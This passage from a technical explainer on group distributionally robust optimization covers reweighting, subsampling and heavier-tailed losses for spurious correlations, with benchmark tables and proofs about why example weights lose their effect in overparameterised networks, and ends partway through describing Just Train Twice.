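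| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM on CelebA and was barely better on MultiNLI. With early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, its worst-group accuracy was 12 to 79 percentage points higher than ERM's. Its average test accuracy was at most 2.8 points below ERM's, and on Waterbirds with the L2 penalty it was slightly higher.

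Under standard training, group DRO still outperformed ERM on Waterbirds, scoring 76.9% compared with 60.0%, although both networks had fitted every training image. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, which is true of the other two datasets. Networks that fit the same data perfectly can still classify new images differently, and on Waterbirds the group weights evidently affected which of these networks training produced.

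The largest gaps in the table also overstate group DRO's advantage, because regularisation made ERM worse. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the L2 penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. When the team tuned each method separately, ERM reached 63.7% and group DRO reached 91.4%. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM, which would leave a gap of about 6 points.

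### Training failure and generalisation failure

A network can do badly on a group in two ways. It may never learn the group's training examples, which is a training failure, or it may learn them and still misclassify new ones, which is a generalisation failure. For each group,

test loss = training loss + generalisation gap.

ERM on CelebA can fail on the worst group either during training or in generalisation. With a strong L2 penalty, it correctly classified 40.4% of the group's training images and 37.8% of its test images, so most of the failure was already present in training, where the network sacrificed accuracy on this group for accuracy on the others. With standard training, it correctly classified 99.9% of the group's training images but only 41.1% of its test images, so nearly all of the failure was in generalisation.

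Group DRO minimizes the highest training loss of any group, so it acts directly only on training loss. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, ERM's solution is already close to optimal for group DRO. Upweighting a group then has little effect because there is almost no loss left to multiply. Sagawa and colleagues link this to a wider tendency for weights to lose their effect in networks that fit every training example.

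Regularisation helps because a network that cannot fit every training example has to leave some errors, and the objective then determines which groups they fall in. It also narrows the generalisation gap, so a gain on the training examples carries over to new ones. On CelebA, group DRO with the L2 penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.4% in training and 86.7% at test time.

The right type of regularisation depends on the network, so both type and strength have to be tuned. For BERT on MultiNLI, L2 penalties at seven strengths from 0.01 to 10 left worst-group accuracy similar or lower, but stopping training after three passes through the data worked. Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group annotations for the validation examples as well as the training examples.

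### The group adjustment

Regularisation leaves a larger gap between training and test accuracy for some groups than for others. In the Waterbirds network with the strong L2 penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for landbirds on land, the largest. If the groups had equal training losses, the smallest group would therefore perform worse at test time.

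Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding an estimate of each group's generalisation gap to its training loss:

min over θ of max over g of (L_g(θ) + C/√n_g),

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the researcher tunes. The square root comes from standard bounds on generalisation, in which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The adjustment matters only because the objective takes a maximum. Under ERM it would add the same constant to the loss of every model and leave the best parameters unchanged.

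On Waterbirds, the best value was C = 2. This adds 2/√56 = 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 = 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. The two groups' adjusted losses are therefore equal when the training loss of waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower than that of landbirds on land.

| Benchmark | Worst group, unadjusted | Worst group, adjusted | Average, unadjusted | Average, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
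| Waterbirds | 84.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The adjustment removed more than a third of the worst group's errors on Waterbirds but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. It helped less on CelebA, where the L2 penalty had already made the gaps more even. CelebA's smallest group also has 1,387 images, so the same C adds only a fifth as much to that group's loss as it does on Waterbirds. Too large a C overcompensates, as it did at C = 4 on Waterbirds, where the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

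### Adaptive weights compared with fixed ones

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with sampling the groups equally. They searched over L2 penalties and stopping points for both methods and ERM, and ran a limited search over C for group DRO.

| Benchmark | ERM, worst group | Equal sampling, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Equal sampling, average | Group DRO, average |
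|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the image datasets, equal sampling gave most of the benefit of group DRO. Group DRO's 3.4-point lead on Waterbirds is modest given standard errors of 1.3 and 1.1 points, and group DRO also had the benefit of the group adjustment. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ERM. Fixed weights compensate for a group's size whether or not the group is hard, and MultiNLI's smallest group is not the one where ERM does worst. The network learned the rare group very well but did worse on others.

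Fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO, even if they are chosen well. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights has the group DRO solution among its minimisers, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Suppose there are two groups and three possible models. The first model has a loss of 0.6 on both groups, the second has losses of 0 and 1, and the third has losses of 1 and 0. The first model has the lowest worst-group loss. But if the groups have weights w and 1 − w, the second and third models have weighted losses of 1 − w and w, and the smaller of these is never above 0.5. Minimising the weighted loss therefore always selects a model with a worst-group loss of 1.

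### Naming the right groups

Group DRO needs group annotations, so someone has to choose the groups in advance, and a poor choice can make the method useless. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested this with image and text datasets that all had the same structure. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Pacemakers were spuriously correlated with the diagnosis, and the correlation held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. On validation data with the same correlations, an ERM network that relied on pacemakers was therefore 11.6 percentage points less accurate for one sex than for the other.

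Using the sexes as groups fails because, however much weight each sex gets, between 80% and 95% of the weighted data still follows the pacemaker shortcut. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis lets training raise the share of patients who contradict the shortcut to one half. The table shows accuracy on balanced test data for whichever value of the second attribute (sex, in the X-ray data) has the lower accuracy, averaged over group DRO and equal sampling.

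| Groups used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% |
| Spurious attribute and label, half the group annotations wrong | 74.1% |

The small losses in the second to fourth rows are within the variation between runs. But across four datasets and four methods, grouping by the second attribute lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping patients by the cause of the disparity helped the worse-off sex most, even when the groups were not based on sex.

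Some mistakes in the groups do little harm. Alloula and colleagues found that splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, and that the gains from group DRO began to shrink only once more than 10% of the group annotations were wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA without the male attribute. They used lipstick as a substitute and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. A rough proxy for the spurious attribute can therefore be enough, but someone still has to suspect what that attribute is.

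Overlapping groups cause a different problem. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) states the usual assumption that the groups are disjoint and together cover all the data. The sixteen groups in the *WILDS* version of CivilComments overlap, so a comment that mentions three identities can receive weight from all three of their groups. The highest group loss is still well defined, but it no longer compares separate parts of a population. Defining one group for each combination of identities and label would make the groups disjoint, but eight identities and two labels give 512 groups, many of which would be tiny or empty.

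### Groups whose loss cannot fall

In the two-group example above, the harder group's loss stayed at 1.5 and its weight rose towards 100%. This can happen in practice if a group's labels are noisy or its inputs carry little information. Extra weight cannot lower such a loss, and it leaves little weight for groups whose loss could still fall.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two groups. Group 1 always produces the value 0.1. Group 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and no estimate can have an expected squared error below 0.25. The model must use either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both groups.

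| Estimate | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy group by 0.03 and raises it on the other by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the highest excess loss, or regret, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss any available model can reach on it. This rule gives 0.3. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves that the worst mixture is still a single group under this measure, so the objective stays just as simple.

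*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand et al., 2026) shows the same problem in trained networks. The paper simulated patients from one population who had undergone different medical tests. The largest group, with 4,000 patients, had only very noisy tests, and its best achievable loss was 1.01, barely better than the 1.10 from guessing. The smallest group, with 100 patients, had informative tests and a best achievable loss of 0.15. Group DRO left the smallest group with an excess loss of 0.51 and the largest with 0.02. This barely reduced the highest excess loss, which was 0.53 under ERM, whereas training on excess loss lowered it to 0.39. In a more unbalanced version, where the smallest group had 30 patients and also the highest loss, group DRO and training on excess loss performed similarly.

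In the simulation, Konti and colleagues could calculate the best achievable losses to score the results, but for training they had to estimate them, as they would with real data. They trained separate models on each group, measured their losses on held-out patients, and subtracted a margin for uncertainty. On records from four cardiology hospitals, this margin cut the estimate for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.238 to 0.076. The highest excess loss across the four hospitals was 0.276 after training on excess loss and 0.197 after group DRO, but these scores depend on the same doubtful estimates. The highest ordinary loss was lower after training on excess loss (0.558) than after group DRO (0.589).

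Theory suggests that better estimates would require many more examples. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies how many examples it takes to get within ε of the best error rate on each of several groups that share the same best classifier. With perfect labels, each extra group adds about 1/ε examples. With a constant rate of label noise, it adds about 1/ε² for complex models, because learning then requires testing whether the classifier is near the best possible on each group. For ε = 0.01, each extra group adds roughly 10,000 examples instead of 100, ignoring constants. This is a worst-case result, but Waterbirds has only 56 examples of waterbirds on land.

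Excess loss can also favour the wrong model. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one model has a loss of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second, while a second model has a loss of slightly more than 0.5 on the first group and exactly 0.4 on the second. The second model seems better, and group DRO picks it. But a third model, useless on the second group, has zero loss on the first, so the lowest losses are 0 on the first group and 0.4 on the second. Relative to these, the first model's highest excess loss is exactly 0.5 and the second model's is slightly more, so minimising excess loss picks the first.

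Other variants limit how much weight one group can take, without estimating what each group could achieve. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes averaging the loss over the worst few groups, so that a single outlier cannot determine the objective. Cao and colleagues allow a penalty for moving the weights away from uniform, and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also has a parameter that controls this distance. With one common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a constant ν, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(L_g/ν). For losses of 0.2 and 1.5 and ν = 1, the harder group gets 79% of the weight, the same share as after 100 steps of the unpenalised algorithm, but with the penalty the share stops growing. At ν = 5 it is 56%. The penalty also limits the weight on a hard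 group that would have improved with more, so choosing ν requires a judgement about why the group is hard.

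## Why can upweighting stop mattering in large networks?

Upweighting can lose its effect once a network makes no errors on the training set, as happened with group DRO on CelebA. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Fitting them all is called interpolation, and researchers often train networks to that point because average test accuracy can keep improving along the way.

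### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They varied the ratio of the two classes' weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. They counted how many test images each network classified as dogs. If the weights work, a network trained with mistakes on dogs weighted 256 times as heavily as mistakes on cats should classify more images as dogs.

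Early in training, the weights affected the fraction of images classified as dogs, but the effect faded, and by the end there was no clear relation. Networks trained with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks with different random starting points. On average, 82% of the weightings gave the same label to a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. Voting cancels some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the weights clearly had no large effect.

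BERT behaved the same way when trained to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In all the experiments, predictions under different weights began to converge only long after training accuracy had reached 100%.

This result could arise because a perfect classifier of cats and dogs has no errors to trade between the classes, so Byrd and Lipton also trained with 5% of the labels in each class flipped. The weights still made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

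An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, but dropout, which sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero during training, did not. The L2 result is awkward in practice because the influence of a class weight then depends on a penalty with no obvious connection to it. In a residual network, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 passes, but it vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. They could not identify the mechanism. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found an early effect on CIFAR-10, and that an L2 penalty restored some of it.

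### The maximum-margin boundary

Byrd and Lipton ran these experiments because of a theorem about linear classifiers. Such a classifier gives an input x the score θ·x and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the score's sign. The margin of an example with label y is

m = y(θ·x),

which is positive when the prediction is correct. The data are linearly separable if some θ gives every example a positive margin.

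The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Once θ separates the data, doubling it doubles every margin and lowers every loss. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction settles down. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings this direction to the maximum-margin solution, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points:

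max over θ of length 1 of minᵢ yᵢ(θ·xᵢ).

This expression contains no example weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give this argument for why the weights don't affect it. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of it in the training set. The copies lie at the same point as the original, so they don't move the widest gap between the classes.

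The algebra also shows why the effect fades gradually. For a weight w,

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight of 256 acts like subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. This matters a great deal when margins are around 2 and hardly at all when they are around 500.

Suppose there is one cat at position 0 on a line and one dog at position 10, and the classifier's score is a(x − b), where b is the boundary and a the steepness. If the dog has a weight of 256, the total loss is approximately

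e^(−ab) + 256 e^(−a(10 − b)).

For a given steepness a, the loss is lowest when the boundary b is at 5 − 2.77/a. At a = 1 the boundary is at 2.2, much closer to the cat. At a = 10 it is at 4.7, and at a = 100 it is at 4.97. Training keeps making the score steeper, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint, where it would have been without the weight.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that linear classifiers reach the same maximum-margin direction under any positive, bounded example weights. They also studied some non-linear networks that can separate the data, trained with an L2-type penalty. They proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best network's margin, relative to the size of its parameters, approaches the same maximum whatever the example weights.

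### A theorem for weights that change

These results concern fixed weights, but many methods adjust the weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases. Its class of generalised reweighting algorithms includes any method that uses a weighted average of the example losses for each training step, even if the weights change between steps. ERM, fixed class weights, CVaR and group DRO are all in this class.

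Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. It has two conditions:

- The training inputs x₁, …, xₙ are linearly independent, so none of them is a combination of the others. This requires at least as many parameters as examples.
- The training loss goes to zero.

The parameters then converge to a solution that depends on the training data and the starting point but not on the example weights. A second theorem shows that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small and every example's weight settles at a positive value.

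The proof follows from the form of the update. With weights qᵢ and learning rate η, each step is

θ ← θ − η Σᵢ qᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Every term in the sum is a multiple of a training input, so the total change in θ is a combination c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, however many steps training takes. To fit the data, the n coefficients must satisfy the n equations θ·xᵢ = yᵢ, which have exactly one solution because the inputs are linearly independent. This solution is the same whatever the example weights, which only affect the path training takes to it.

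Take two examples, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label −1, and start from θ = (0, 0, 0). Every θ that training can reach has the form

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ = (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂).

Fitting the two labels requires 2c₁ + c₂ = 1 and c₁ + 2c₂ = −1, so c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1. Training ends at (1, −1, 0) under every positive weighting that fits both examples.

The first step does depend on the weights. With a learning rate of 0.5 and equal weights of 0.5, it leads to (0.25, −0.25, 0), which predicts 0.25 for the first example and −0.25 for the second. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it leads to (0.45, −0.05, 0.4), which predicts 0.85 for the first example, close to its label of 1, but 0.35 for the second, which has the wrong sign until later steps correct it.

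Other parameters, such as (2, 0, −1), fit the data equally well, but training from zero cannot reach them. Training from (1, 1, −1) ends at (2, 0, −1). Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest improving robustness with more training data or a better starting point, such as pretraining on a large dataset.

They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training. On any test input of bounded size, the eventual gap between the reweighted network's output and ERM's shrinks to zero as the width grows. The proof also requires a small learning rate, a smooth enough activation function and a particular initialisation. For classification with the logistic loss, they prove that linear models trained with such weights converge to the maximum-margin direction.

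A weak L2 penalty does little to restore the effect of upweighting. Zhai and colleagues show that if the penalised network's training loss still falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by an amount of order √ε. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Their parameters differed when the penalty was raised to 10, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

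Ordinary networks are neither linear nor infinitely wide, so the theorem describes them only roughly. On Waterbirds, for example, group DRO still outperformed ERM at interpolation.

### What the weights change before the end

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow, so the path matters in practice. Xu and colleagues bound the distance from that direction after t steps by a quantity proportional to

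(log n + D + M) / (γ log t),

where γ is the largest achievable margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set. The ideal set puts more weight on the examples closest to the final boundary. Upweighting hard examples can therefore speed up training on separable data. But because t appears only through its logarithm, halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

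Reaching the maximum-margin boundary sooner helps only if that boundary is good. Wang and colleagues prove that it can be poor for rare classes. In their model of two clusters in a very high-dimensional space, the boundary's error on a balanced test set is at least one eighth when the training classes are unbalanced enough.

For rare classes, the more relevant benefit of upweighting is that the network learns them earlier. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without upweighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at about step 183. When each class's loss was weighted in inverse proportion to its size, the network made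 balanced progress on all four by step 70. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

They explain the order with a simplified two-layer model and the squared loss. Let R be the ratio of the common to the rare class size. Without weights, the delay between learning the first distinction and the last, as a multiple of the time taken to learn the first, is √R − 1. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, it is

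√2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1,

which never exceeds 0.42. For R = 100, the delay falls from 9 to 0.29. Both versions of the model end with the same outputs.

### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, which is why a weight only shifts the margin by a fixed amount. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly. Above a chosen margin β, the loss is

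1 / (m − (β − 1))^α,

and below β it can be a scaled version of the logistic loss. With α = 1 and β = 1, the tail is simply 1/m. In the example of the cat at 0 and the dog at 10, the total loss with a weight of 256 on the dog becomes

1/(ab) + 256/(a(10 − b)).

The steepness a now divides both terms, so it doesn't affect the best boundary, which stays at b = 10/17, or about 0.6, however long training goes on. Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers in general, gradient descent converges to a direction that depends on the example weights and leaves larger margins around examples with more weight.

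The usual weights may then be too small. In their two-cluster model, where the common class has τ times as many examples as the rare class, a weight of about τ³ on the rare class balances the gradients. Inverse-frequency weighting gives a weight of only τ.

They tested the idea on a 2% sample of CelebA with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images, and on CIFAR-10 with ten cats for every dog. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets. Larger weights are the ordinary weights squared for CelebA and raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Except in the last column, training continued after the networks fitted every training example.

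| Data | Loss | No weights | Ordinary weights | Larger weights | Ordinary weights, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA sample | Cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| CelebA sample | Polynomial tail | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Cats and dogs | Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Cats and dogs | Polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 63.4% |

As the theory predicts, upweighting raised accuracy with the new loss but not with cross-entropy. But on CelebA, stopping early with ordinary cross-entropy worked better than training to interpolation with the new loss and larger weights. The heavier-tailed loss is therefore most useful when there is a reason to fit every training example.

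### Removing examples instead of weighting them

Byrd and Lipton found that removing training examples changes a network's predictions even when weighting the loss does not. When they discarded part of one class, the trained networks assigned more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that making a network larger can lower its worst-group accuracy even when rare groups are upweighted (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020). They trained residual networks of different widths on CelebA with inverse-frequency group weights. The narrowest network had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. The widest networks fitted every training image and had higher average test accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear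 classifiers on random features computed from a fixed network's output. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 random features, but at most 57.6% for classifiers large enough to fit the whole training set.

Their explanation concerns how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 bird photographs have the expected background and 100 do not, and that the bird is hard to make out in a fifth of all the photographs. A model that relies on the background must memorise the 100 photographs with unexpected backgrounds, while a model that relies on the bird must memorise the 200 in which the bird is unclear. Memorising an example takes larger parameters, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small ones, so the model ends up relying on the background. Giving the 100 unusual photographs more weight does not change how many photographs either model must memorise.

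Discarding 800 of the 900 ordinary photographs leaves 200 in total. The background model must still memorise 100 of them, but the bird model must memorise only 40.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one useful feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that the model can use to memorise examples. If the spurious feature is reliable enough and the minority groups make up at most one example in 2,001, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. In simulations, larger models did better than smaller ones on the worst group when the groups were balanced or the spurious feature carried little information.

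Subsampling worked well on real images. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy and 88.9% average accuracy. The best small network, trained with weighting on all the images, reached 74.4% and 88.7%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues' results are more mixed. Cutting their CelebA sample to equal groups left only 132 images but raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to 72.1%, with a standard error of 8.6 points. A tuned polynomial-tailed loss reached 53.3%. But on cats and dogs, discarding cats lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 58.5%. That dataset is unbalanced but was not built around a spurious correlation, so removing examples may have discarded information without removing a shortcut.

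### When weights keep their effect

Weights can keep their effect if something stops the network from fitting every training example. Early stopping and a strong L2 penalty both do this, and both helped group DRO. However, Zhai and colleagues caution that on several realistic benchmarks, reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

A model can also be too small to fit the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case in last-layer retraining, which freezes a trained network and fits only its final linear layer again. They assume two classes with bell-shaped distributions and the squared loss. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of features per training example. The weight on the rare class that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

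(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, and the second corrects for limited data. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the weight is 7 instead of 4. The weight grows without limit as δ approaches 2π, which is 0.4 features per example here. Beyond that point, no weight can equalise the errors.

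In this setting, weighting beats subsampling because subsampling discards examples, leaving fewer per feature. For one distance between the classes, Stromberg and colleagues' formulas give an error rate of 5.5% on both classes with the best weight and 9.1% after subsampling. The advantage that Sagawa and colleagues found for subsampling therefore depends on the model being large enough to fit all the training data.

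The formula was a useful but imprecise guide on real images. Most of a network's final features carry little information, so Stromberg and colleagues counted only the directions that held 99% of the variation. There were three for the task of recognising straight hair in CelebA. With 20 retraining images, this raises the recommended weight from 3.8 to 5.3, and the larger weight clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 images, the formula almost matches the inverse-frequency weight, which was not the best in practice.

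The result should also not apply to training that goes through the data only once. Each step uses examples the network has not seen, so the network cannot have lowered their loss by memorising them. As long as the loss on new examples stays well above zero, the weights should influence which errors remain. Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment gives indirect support, since the predictions still depended on the weights after the usual three or four passes. The recent experiments do not settle the matter, because Zhao and Thrampoulidis used 220 images many times over and Stromberg and colleagues retrained only a final layer.

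## Can a model's own errors reveal the groups it neglects?

Group DRO and inverse-frequency weighting both require a group label for every training example, which often nobody can provide. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a speech recogniser with millions of users that works badly for people with minority accents. Its developers may not ask users about their background, and may not know in advance which groups need protection. Naming only some of the groups is not enough, because minimising the highest loss among the known groups gives no direct control over the loss on the others, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows.

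A model's losses and errors can be computed without group annotations, and examples from a neglected group should be common among those with the highest losses or the most errors. Some researchers therefore train directly on the highest-loss examples. Others use one model's mistakes to decide which examples to emphasize when training a second model.

### The worst subpopulation above a given size

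CVaR suits this problem because it limits the loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, named or not. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

min over η of (η + (1/α) × the average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)).

This replaces a search for the worst subpopulation with a search over a single number, η. The best η is the loss that separates the hardest fraction α of examples from the rest. Only examples with a loss above η contribute, and they all have the same weight.

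Hashimoto and colleagues consider every reweighting of the data within a limited chi-square divergence, which is the average squared difference between the weights and 1. They set the limit at (1/α − 1)², which is wide enough to include every group. The highest loss within it is

min over η of (η + C × the square root of the average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)²),

where C = √(1 + (1/α − 1)²). An example's weight is now proportional to how far its loss exceeds η. With η = 1, a loss of 3 gets four times the weight of a loss of 1.5. In practice, the researcher can treat η as a setting to tune and train the network on the squared excess.

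Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that the chi-square value is also an upper bound on the worst group's loss, and that it is never tighter than CVaR. Both bounds can be loose. Suppose group A has 20 examples, each with a loss of 1, and group B has 80, of which 60 have a loss of 0 and 20 have a loss of 3. Group A is the worst group, because its average loss is 1 and group B's is 0.75. With α = 0.2, however, both formulas give 3, and all the weight goes to the 20 examples in group B with a loss of 3.

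The approach can work very well in simple models. Duchi and Namkoong estimate a single centre for several populations under squared error. If 90% of the points cluster around 0 and 10% around 10, minimising the average loss gives 1. Minimising CVaR gives an estimate that approaches 5, equally far from both groups, as α shrinks towards zero. This requires no record of which population each point came from.

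Hashimoto and colleagues tested the chi-square version on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets in one of the dialects and rated the system. For African-American English, the median rating rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English. Retention matters because poorly served users may leave, which shrinks their group further in the next training set. The researchers simulated this process from the survey answers rather than observing it. The autocomplete system was a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it and is much simpler than a modern network.

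The results on large networks are less encouraging. Zhai and colleagues trained on CelebA and measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. The chi-square version raised worst-group accuracy to 67.8% and lowered average accuracy to 83.9%. On CivilComments, neither method changed worst-group accuracy by more than a percentage point. On COMPAS, a small dataset for predicting reoffending, both did worse than ERM.

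Training was also unstable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one pass to another was 21.5 points for CVaR and 8.6 for ERM. The best value of α was 0.1 for CVaR and 0.3 for the chi-square version, although the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data. Zhai and colleagues blame outliers for much of the trouble and propose ignoring the examples with the highest losses.

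### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, first asked when a spurious correlation does harm. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour. A network trained to recognise the digits scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on images without the correlation. When they trained a network to recognise the colours instead, it scored 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the intended one.

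The harmful correlation was also visible in the losses. The loss quickly fell to near zero on images with the usual colour, but on the other images it rose at first and began to fall only later. Nam and colleagues used this difference to train two networks side by side, one biased and one debiased.

The biased network should rely on the shortcut as much as possible. Its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the recorded label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, an example at p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient and one at p = 0.01 keeps 10%. This is roughly the opposite of focal loss, since it exaggerates whatever the network finds easy.

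The debiased network uses cross-entropy with the example weight

w = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the losses of the biased and debiased networks. If these are 3.0 and 0.5, the weight is 0.86. If they are 0.02 and 0.5, it is 0.04.

With 99.5% of digits in their usual colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used colour annotations, reached 59.7%, but this test measured average accuracy over all combinations of digit and colour, not the worst-group performance that group DRO targets. In the 99% version, Learning from Failure reached 74.0% when the biased network was trained with a loss that exaggerates its bias, but only 49.9%, no better than ordinary training, when that network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A network trained with cross-entropy learns something about the digits as well as the colours, so its errors are a poorer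 guide to the neglected groups.

### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues simplified the idea in *Just Train Twice*. Their method trains the two networks one after the other, both with ordinary losses:

1. Train a network with ERM for T passes through the data, then stop.
2. Collect every training example that this network misclassifies. These examples form the error set.
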